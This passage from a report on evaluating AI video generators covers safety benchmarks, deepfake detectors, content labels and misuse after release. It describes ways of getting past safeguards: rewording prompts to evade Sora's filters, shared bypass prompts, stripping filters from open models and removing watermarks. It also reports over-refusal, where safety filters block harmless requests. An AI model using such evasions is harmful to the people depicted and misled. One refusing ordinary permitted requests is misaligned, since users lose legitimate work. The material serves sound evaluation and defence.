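GPT-4o scored each clip based on one frame per second, and a score above 50% counted as harmful. Sixty volunteers also watched the full clips, with at least three people per clip. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the volunteers' ranged from 0.627 to 0.896, depending on the kind of harm.

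Agreement between GPT-4o and people was lowest for harmful links between elements, where GPT-4o reported more harm than people did for all nine generators. GPT-4o was also given the original prompt, which may have influenced its ratings even though its instructions said to judge only the frames. Ratings can also differ widely when the correlation is fairly high. For copyright, the correlation was 0.717, but the infringement rate for Kling, a Chinese generator, was 85.7% according to GPT-4o and 38.1% according to people.

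These are the volunteers' ratings for six of the nine generators, as the share of prompts that led to a harmful clip:

| Generator | Pornography | Gore | Public figures | Copyright | Average of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora-Plan | 19.7% | 26.1% | 27.3% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| Kling | 4.7% | 47.5% | 48.1% | 38.1% | 27.2% |
| Gen3 | 0.0% | 18.0% | 100.0% | 57.1% | 37.9% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 0.0% | 45.9% | 85.2% | 95.2% | 50.5% |
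| Pika | 29.4% | 70.5% | 96.3% | 9.5% | 51.2% |
| Open-Sora | 44.7% | 75.4% | 85.2% | 38.1% | 61.9% |

No generator was the safest on every kind of harm. Gen3 and Stable Video Diffusion blocked pornography completely but did little to protect public figures or trademarks. Some of the percentages are based on very few clips. For example, the copyright figures are consistent with a sample of only 21 prompts.

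### Safe, or unable to draw the scene?

Open-Sora-Plan has the lowest average in the table, although it had no filter for harmful content. Miao and colleagues attribute much of this result to weak generation. Many of its public figures were unrecognisable, and it couldn't draw a clear logo. Pika also did well on copyright, but apparently because the company had trained it to leave out logos as a safeguard.

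Miao and colleagues conclude that capability and safety trade off, and predict that harm will increase as generators improve. Their evidence is mixed. They point out that Pika, Ying and Vidu, which were good at continuous action, posed more temporal risk than other commercial generators. But Open-Sora, which they describe as weak at understanding subtle prompts, had the highest rates of harmful action sequences and transformations. They inferred capability from the clips instead of measuring it separately.

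SafeGen-Bench scored video generators from 2024 on both harm and quality. Gen3-Turbo had the lowest scores for harm (17.1) and quality (46.9), and CogVideoX had the highest (44.5 and 66.8). A developer can still reduce harm and improve quality at once, since Kling was less harmful than the open model I2VGen-XL and better at following prompts.

### VMDT: counting refusals and harmful clips separately

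*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven video generators on five dimensions: safety, hallucination (whether the clip shows what the user asked for), fairness, privacy and resistance to prompts altered to cause errors. The safety test uses 780 harmful prompts and measures how often each generator refused and how often it produced harmful content.

| Generator | Requests refused | Harmful clips |
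|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 0% | 24% |
| OpenSora 1.2 | 0% | 33% |
| Vchitect-2.0 | 0% | 33% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0% | 36% |
| Pika | 3% | 40% |
| Luma | 25% | 17% |
| Nova Reel | 63% | 10% |

The first four are open models. They never refused, but only about a quarter to a third of their clips were harmful. They produced even less harmful content when the prompt disguised its intent, which Potter and colleagues attribute to the models' limited ability. A more capable generator isn't necessarily more harmful. Luma was the most accurate of the seven in the hallucination test, at 67.6%, but had the second-lowest rate of harmful clips.

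T2VSafetyBench includes rapid flashing, which can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. GPT-4o judged each clip from ten frames, which can't show rapid flashing. It agreed with people on 86% of clips overall, but that figure doesn't measure how well it detects flashing.

In the fairness test, all seven generators showed White people and younger people more often than other groups. In the privacy test, they copied little of their training footage, though VideoCrafter2 sometimes reproduced watermarks from it.

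Potter and colleagues also report how results change with model size, but for 19 models that describe videos, not for the generators. The larger models had stronger age and gender stereotypes and were better at working out where someone had filmed a video, which is a privacy risk. Safety did not correlate with size. These results don't show whether a larger generator would be safer than a smaller one.

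### Separating refusal from failure

Suppose evaluators send 100 harmful requests to each of two generators (the numbers are invented):

| Generator | Refused | Clip without the harmful scene | Harmful clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no filter | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| B, with a filter | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Both have a harm rate of 30%. If *r* is the share of requests refused and *c* is the share of the remaining requests that lead to a harmful clip, then

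harm rate = (1 − *r*) × *c*

The harm rate is 1 × 0.30 for A and 0.40 × 0.75 for B, which is 30% in both cases. Suppose both companies release better versions with *c* = 0.90 and leave the filters unchanged. A's harm rate rises to 90% and B's to 36%. An evaluator who had recorded only the harm rate would not have predicted this difference.

The middle column still doesn't show why a clip lacks the harmful scene. The generator may have been unable to draw it, or its training may have steered it away. Evaluators can tell these apart by adding a harmless request of similar difficulty, such as a judo match to pair with a street fight. If both clips show a tangle of limbs, the generator probably can't draw people grappling. If only the judo looks right, its training probably steered it away from the fight.

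Even leading video generators can fail at harmless scenes. In The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026), they produced videos, but none showed the dance the journalists had requested.

Refusal counts alone can also make a model look more harmful than it is. When ADL tested video generators with 50 hateful prompts in 2025, Sora 2 refused 30, Google's Veo 3 refused ten, Hedra's Character-3 refused two and the original Sora refused none. But the original Sora did not necessarily make 50 hateful clips, because the videos varied in how closely they followed the prompts, according to ADL.

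### Generators that accept photos and produce sound

*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent results. It tests generators that return video with sound, using 11,024 harmful requests that each combine two or more types of input (text, images, audio or video). Three safety experts judged every clip. A clip counted as harmful only if it showed the intended harmful scene.

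| Generator | Requests tested | Led to a harmful clip |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 11,024 | 91.7% |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 5,024 | 78.8% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 9,324 | 73.2% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 11,024 | 34.0% |

The first three are open models, while Seedance 2.0 is a commercial service with its own safeguards. Two of the generators couldn't be compared on the full set, so small differences between the open models mean little. All three rates are still far above those of the open models in VMDT. The requests are different and harder to filter, but better generation has probably contributed to the higher rates, as Miao and colleagues predicted.

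Seedance's results split the same way as the invented example. It returned no video for 3,804 requests, which Jiang and colleagues count as refusals. It made 3,470 clips without the intended harm and 3,750 harmful ones, so about 52% of its clips were harmful. ByteDance has since released Seedance 2.5, which may behave differently.

In 1,450 of the requests, each input was harmless by itself, but the combination was harmful. Seedance produced a harmful clip for about 29% of these requests, and LTX-2 for about 84%.

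Model judges did badly on these clips. By majority vote, three judges labeled 49% of them harmful, compared with 76% for the experts, so a benchmark that relied on the judges would have made these generators look much safer. All three experts agreed on 96% of the clips, but the three judges agreed on only 62%. The judges missed harm that depended on picture and sound together, as well as harmful text and symbols within the frames.

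These rates come from requests designed to cause harm, so they don't show how often ordinary users see a harmful clip. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* gives the same warning about its own tests of still images.

Companies publish less about their video generators. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the model card for a generator that accepts text, images, audio and video, lists harm from innocent use as one of two main safety concerns but gives no safety figures. Google has held back the model's ability to change what people say in a video. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* reports three outcomes for still images, a format that would also work for video. With one of the new models, 77.0% of test prompts led to a safe image, the system blocked an unsafe image for 21.9%, and an unsafe image reached the user for 1.09%.

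### False refusals

As with chat models, evaluators also need to send harmless requests and count how many the system wrongly blocks. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports this rate along with how often the system blocks harmful content. OpenAI first ran the prompts through a version of the model without refusals, then checked which of the resulting clips its safety system blocked.

| Type of content | Unsafe clips missed | Harmless clips blocked |
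|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Sexual content, with a likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

The system caught nearly every unsafe clip about self-harm but also blocked 5.4% of the harmless ones, the highest rate in the table. Even a low rate of false refusals can affect many people. If 100 of 10,000 clips are unsafe, a filter as accurate as this system was on violence would block about 95 of them along with 297 harmless clips, so three-quarters of its blocks would be mistakes. Everyday harmless clips are probably easier to recognise than those in OpenAI's test, so the real share of mistakes may be lower. These figures cover only the check on finished clips, and a filter on the prompt can cause further false refusals.

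Filters have particular trouble with news, medicine and art, where a legitimate clip may look much like a harmful one. A broadcaster might want to reconstruct an air raid, a hospital might need a film about breast examination, and a director might want a battle scene. T2VSafetyBench contains such prompts too. It counts a woman running in Nike shoes as a trademark risk, and its prompt for a Ku Klux Klan march could come from a history programme. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts could lead to excessive censorship.

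Nobody seems to have published a large benchmark of false refusals for video, or one that covers news and medical requests. For still images, *OVERT* (2025) has 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky and 1,785 unsafe ones. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Some refusals in that study disappeared when the researchers tried again or explained that the content was fictional.

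The evidence for video is mostly anecdotal. In a Google forum post titled *Omni video editing instantly rejects harmless prompts in Flow and Gemini app*, a user complained that the system rejected a request to give a clip a green tint.

A test for these fields would need journalists, doctors and film-makers to write the requests and judge the clips. It should also record any alternative the product offers when it refuses a request. For example, a generator that refuses to imitate real war footage but makes a clearly labelled animation may still give a broadcaster what it needs.

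### What evaluators can't generate

T2VSafetyBench's 14 kinds of harmful content don't include sexual material involving children, which is among the most serious harms a generator could produce. OpenAI's system card describes dedicated safeguards against it but gives no figures for how well they work. Creating or possessing such material is a crime in many countries, so outside researchers can't simply prompt a generator for it and grade the results.

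They could test a prompt filter with the generator disconnected, so that a harmful request the filter misses produces no video. But this wouldn't test the check on finished clips or catch harm that appears only in the video. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on the company's own account.

Legal material can also harm the people who review it. Miao and colleagues warned their volunteers beforehand, let them withdraw at any time and gave them a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Publishing the prompts is also risky, because anyone could use them to make the same clips. Miao and colleagues share their filter-evading prompts only on request, and Jiang and colleagues plan to restrict access to their benchmark. These restrictions make misuse harder, but fewer people can check the results.

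## Sora 2 and open-weight models: measuring misuse after release

Prompt tests like T2VSafetyBench estimate what a video generator will produce when someone asks for something harmful. They don't show how many people will ask, how often they will try again after a refusal, or who will believe the clip. Evidence on those questions can only come after release, and there is less of it. Most comes from small tests by journalists, counts of search results, and experiments with programs that try to detect fakes.

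### Sora 2's safety tests and consent rules

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, along with a social media app for sharing its videos. In the tests reported in OpenAI's system card, the safety system missed less than 5% of unsafe clips in every category tested, but the categories didn't include false news, fraud or impersonation. According to the card, classifiers can't easily detect some deceptive content because it depends on context. OpenAI therefore also relied on a moving watermark and on metadata stored in each file that records the video's origin.

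At launch, Sora was supposed to block videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo. Users could let everyone, a small circle of friends or nobody else use their face, and could remove any video that showed them, according to GBH's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025). OpenAI later let people upload photos of family and friends after attesting that everyone shown had consented. Unlike cameo, this relies on the uploader's word, so the people shown may never learn that the video exists. The system card gives no figure for how often a likeness got past the consent rules.

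### Twenty false news stories

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested for one of the harms missing from OpenAI's tests. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora*, took 20 false claims that had recently spread online and asked Sora for a video of each. If Sora refused, they reworded the prompt up to twice, for instance by changing "ICE agent" to "immigration official". Sora made videos for 11 claims on the first attempt and for a total of 16 after rewording. Most looked like news broadcasts. Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl, but one video showed a supposed company spokesperson ending its sponsorship.

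The final 80% is a pass@k score, which makes sense here because someone spreading a hoax can ignore the refusals. But with only 20 claims, the true rate for similar claims could be from about 56% to 94%. NewsGuard also left out six recent claims about named public officials because OpenAI's policy was to block them. If Sora had blocked all six, the rate would have been 16 of 26, or 62%.

This result is compatible with OpenAI's much lower figures because the two tests used different kinds of content. A newsreader at a desk looks harmless, and a filter can't determine from the picture and sound alone whether the story is true.

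Results for an online service can also go out of date within days. On 10 October, Sora blocked prompts that named President Zelensky but made videos resembling him when asked for "Ukraine's wartime chief". The same trick failed on 15 and 16 October.

### What users made, and why Sora closed

Three Sora videos that seemed to show police detaining and pepper-spraying Antifa protesters drew millions of views in October 2025. Rubinson and Chomnalez report that many users appeared to believe the videos, although they still carried the Sora watermark. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) reports that users shared prompts to get around the limits on sexual content, and that a civil rights group documented racist, homophobic and misogynistic clips. AP (2026) reports that OpenAI cracked down on videos of public figures such as Michael Jackson and Martin Luther King Jr. only after protests from family estates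 and an actors' union.

These examples show that the misuse happened, but not how common it was. To calculate a rate, researchers would also need the total number of clips, and only OpenAI had a full record of those.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the website and app closed on 26 April, and the API was scheduled to close on 24 September. In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson cited growing demand for computing power and said the research team would work on simulating the world for robotics. The spokesperson didn't give misuse as a reason. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI wanted to move resources to more profitable investments.

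### Tracing sexual deepfakes to a few models

OpenAI could change Sora's filters overnight or switch the service off, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such control over copies people have already downloaded.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, investigated which open-weight generators people use to make sexual imagery of others without their consent. The team didn't seek out or view such imagery, so it used sexual content in general as a stand-in. It searched for the names of ten popular model families on six Reddit forums, three of them sexual. It also searched CivitAI, the most popular site for sharing models adapted for sexual content, and an archive of CivitAI's models. Each cell below gives a family's share of the non-sexual results, then its share of the sexual ones:

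| Model family | Reddit search results | Models on CivitAI and the archive | Videos on CivitAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8%, 40.1% | 41.2%, 62.0% | 90.6%, 94.1% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0%, 45.5% | 8.8%, 7.8% | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7%, 6.0% | 23.7%, 15.9% | 3.3%, 4.9% |
| LTX-Video | 10.9%, 0.5% | 2.5%, 5.9% | 6.1%, 1.0% |

The evidence that people use a model disproportionately for sexual content is strongest for Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Wan's share of the sexual results was larger than its share of the non-sexual results in all three comparisons. But Wan also made 91% of the non-sexual videos, so its 94% share of the sexual ones mostly reflects its popularity on the site. Kamachee and colleagues say HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video are also used disproportionately for sexual content, though each had a larger share of the sexual results in only one of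 the three comparisons.

Search results are a rough measure of abuse. A Reddit result may be a question or a complaint, and a sexual video may show an invented person or a consenting adult. Search results also miss clips that people make at home and share privately.

### Choices by developers and distributors

Kamachee and colleagues argue that choices by some developers and distribution sites foreseeably lead to abuse. The developers don't effectively filter sexual material out of a model's training data, then release the model openly without adequate safeguards. The sites don't actively look for and remove versions that people have adapted for abuse.

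Their main evidence for filtering comes from still images. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1 on data that contained a lot of sexual material, but filtered such material out for version 2. CivitAI later had 37,075 sexual models based on version 1 and 186 based on version 2. This comparison exaggerates the effect of filtering, because version 2 was much less popular overall. The ratio of sexual to other models, a fairer comparison, fell from 0.49 for version 1 to 0.20 for version 2. Even that isn't a controlled experiment, since people who wanted sexual images could stay with version 1.

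Alibaba reported filtering inappropriate content from the training data for Wan 2.1 but gave few details, and the filtering didn't prevent the problem with Wan. Most of the ten developers published little or nothing about safeguards against this kind of abuse, and only one replied when the team asked for more information. The study therefore can't show how much abuse any particular safeguard prevented.

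Distributors can make abuse harder, but users can move the files to other sites. In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, the model-sharing site CivitAI banned models designed to recreate real people. Users then archived more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, another model-sharing site. Some stayed up for nearly five months despite requests to remove them.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that new safeguards can still help even though Wan is already available, because inconvenience deters casual offenders, many of them teenagers. They point to film and music piracy, where a study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured a similar effect for sexual deepfakes.

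Keeping a model closed isn't enough to prevent misuse either. Users of xAI's closed Grok model generated up to 7,751 sexualised images in an hour in January 2026.

### Testing a model that others can retrain

A prompt test of an open-weight model measures the version its developer released, which may not be the version people use. Anyone can delete a safety filter that is separate from the model. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on a small set of examples, and share the result as a small add-on file. CivitAI hosts thousands of such files for making sexual videos.

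The earlier formula for the harm rate, (1 − *r*) × *c*, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model's filter refuses 60% of harmful requests (*r*), and 25% of the rest lead to a harmful clip (*c*). The developer would measure a harm rate of 10%. A user who deletes the filter raises it to 25%. If fine-tuning then teaches the model the scenes it used to get wrong and *c* rises to 90%, the harm rate also rises to 90%. These numbers are invented, but both changes are possible with any open-weight model.

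Evaluators therefore need to fine-tune the model themselves and report how much effort it took to produce harmful content. None of the ten developers reported doing this. In research on image generators, one method for removing sexual content from a model withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning. Such a number is more informative than a refusal rate, though a determined user can train for longer.

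### Can detectors tell?

Once a clip is online, a platform may not know which model made it and may have to judge from the footage whether it is synthetic. Researchers usually score detectors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic video gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%.

Many detectors were trained on face swaps, in which someone alters part of a real recording. *SynthForensics* (Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues, 2026) tested such detectors on videos of entirely synthetic people. The team wrote descriptions of 1,363 real videos and had five open-weight generators recreate each one, producing 6,815 clips. Because the clips matched the scenes in the real videos, a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising the subject. The detectors' AUC was on average 29 points lower on these clips than on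 face swaps.

Leotta and colleagues have since expanded the collection to 20,445 clips from eight text-to-video models, seven of which also animate photos. Twelve face-based detectors lost an average of 27 points. The best fell from 99.6% to 86.6%, and the worst from 99.7% to 44.8%. Three detectors designed for fully synthetic video scored between 41% and 71%. Heavy compression, which can happen when people share a video online, lowered the average for all 15 detectors from 68% to 45%.

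Training on the new clips fixed much of this, but the worst detector, which rose to 98.4% on them, fell to 57.1% on the old face swaps. A platform receives both kinds of fake, so it may need to run several detectors. When the team trained nine detectors from scratch on clips from four generators, seven also scored at least 87% on clips from four generators left out of training. That is encouraging, although these scores are for uncompressed clips.

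### Crisis footage

RA-Bench tests AI-video detectors on wars, disasters and other events where a fake could cause panic. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine video generators the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips, along with a description. This imitates someone who turns a genuine news photo into a false video. The team then tested 19 detectors on the resulting 16,056 synthetic clips.

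Seven of the 19 systems were conventional detectors, which had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% in earlier tests. In this test, their average AUC was between 43.9% and 57.3%, depending on the generator. Ten were general models such as Gemini and Qwen. The best of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 63.4% of the time, with real and synthetic clips weighted equally. The last two were general models with extra training in detection. One of them, Skyra, did much worse when the team replaced the timestamps on its frames with frame numbers, so it had apparently relied more on timing than on the images.

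Twenty people also judged the clips without knowing where they came from. They recognized synthetic clips 60.3% of the time, but those from Seedance 2.0 only 40.7% of the time. They mistook real footage for synthetic 22.8% of the time. For 633 synthetic clips, all five people who saw the clip answered "real".

Reposting made detection harder. Liang and colleagues re-encoded a sample of the clips, halved the resolution, lowered the frame rate and added a fake news badge. After these changes, the two specially trained models detected an average of 1.4% of synthetic clips across their settings, down from 46.0%. On re-encoded clips, adding the badge alone cut the detection rate from 29.9% to 14.0%, although the badge changed nothing in the scene.

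Liang and colleagues note that their test covers only silent clips made from an image, and that viewers online also see captions and comments, which can affect what they believe.

### When most videos are real

As with a filter for unsafe clips, most of a good detector's alarms can be false if few videos are synthetic. Let *b* be the share of videos that are synthetic, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of real videos that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged videos that are really synthetic is

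*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploaded videos are synthetic, and a detector catches 95% of them with 5% false alarms. It flags 95 synthetic videos and 495 real ones, so only about 16% of the flagged videos are synthetic. The table compares this with results from RA-Bench, again assuming that 1% of uploads are synthetic:

| Who judges | Synthetic videos flagged | Real videos flagged | Share of flagged videos that are synthetic |
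|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in the example | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Average conventional detector, open-weight generators | 7 | 495 | 1.3% |
| Average conventional detector, closed generators | 4 | 495 | 0.9% |
| Human reviewers | 60 | 2,257 | 2.6% |

Picking videos at random would give 1%, so the average conventional detector is almost useless here. The detector in the example could still help a platform decide which videos a person should check first. But it would be a bad basis for automatic labels, because five of every six labels would be wrong, and some of the wrong ones could discredit genuine footage of a disaster or a crime.

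Asking a chatbot may not reveal whether a video is AI-generated. NewsGuard found that three leading chatbots failed to identify 78% to 95% of Sora videos as AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*.

### Do labels survive posting?

With labels, viewers don't have to guess from the footage whether a video is AI-generated. But a label helps only if the generator marks the file, the mark survives editing and uploading, and the platform displays the label where viewers will notice it. Tests have found failures at each stage.

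OpenAI said every Sora video carried Content Credentials, the industry's standard metadata, but an outside check, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, found it only in videos downloaded without the visible watermark. The visible watermark is easy to remove. Rubinson and Chomnalez used a free online tool that took about four minutes and left only slight blurring.

Platforms can also remove the metadata that identifies a video's origin. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested eight platforms with one Sora clip that had its Content Credentials intact. All eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

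In a larger audit in March 2026, described in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. All except Instagram did better than in an audit the previous October.

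Both tests used tools from companies that had promised to help identify AI content. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no mark, so platforms probably label a smaller share of deceptive clips than of the test clips. A missing label therefore doesn't show that a clip is real.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on the synthetic audio, images, video and text their systems generate. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems that came onto the market from that date, and on 2 December for older ones. The EU also requires clear labels on deepfakes, with exemptions for artistic, satirical and fictional works, according to *EU Enforces Mandatory AI Content Labels to Combat Deepfakes* (2026).

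It is too early to know how well companies are complying. Repeating Indicator's audit would show whether labels have become more common. A new audit should include open-weight generators, because users who run the software themselves may be able to turn off the marking.

### Counting harm to people who never used the system

A sexual deepfake can harm someone who has never opened a video generator. Surveys of users would miss this person, and a count of harmful clips can give a misleading picture of how many people are affected. Here are two services with invented numbers:

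| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Clips made without consent | 200 | 40 |
| People shown | 1 | 40 |
| Typical time online | 1 hour | 3 months |

Service A produced five times as many harmful clips as Service B, but B harmed 40 times as many people and left the clips online far longer. A useful report would give all three figures, along with the number of clips that reappeared after removal. It should also record views, but they are a poor measure of harm by themselves, because a clip that only a student's classmates see may hurt the student more than a widely shared clip hurts a politician.

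Official reports of abuse are another source of data on misuse, but they depend on someone noticing, and people can't report a video of themselves that they don't know exists. Kamachee and colleagues cite the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, whose reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. These figures also cover child exploitation that doesn't involve video, such as written grooming guides, and some of the increase may come from better detection.

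For legal but harmful material, such as fake endorsements, researchers could estimate how much they have missed by running two independent searches. If one finds 60 clips, the other finds 50, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 20 = 150. Since the two searches together found 90 different clips, about 60 would still be missing. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same popular clips, and it can't include clips that people share only in private.

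Consent rules are easier to test. Researchers could upload photos of volunteers who have agreed to the test but haven't given the service permission, then try to make harmless clips of them. They would measure how often the service makes the clip, whether it tells the person shown, and how quickly that person can get the clip removed. The test should include volunteers without an account, since a control that works only inside the app doesn't protect them.

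Some people, such as those who have died, can't take part in such a test or complain about a fake. Indicator's *AI labels* lists a January 2026 report on deepfakes that mock the dead and harm their families. Relatives and other representatives need a way to report such videos, and evaluators should count their reports separately from complaints by the people shown.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, EU bans on apps that make fake nude images and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. Counting the apps that disappear would be a simple way to track the app ban, but the remaining apps could still harm as many people as before.

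Closing a generator doesn't remove the clips people have already saved, so anyone shown in them may still need help finding and removing copies. When Sora shut down, civil society groups criticised the lack of redress for people it had harmed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's introduction to Field (2026), *Why OpenAI killed Sora*.
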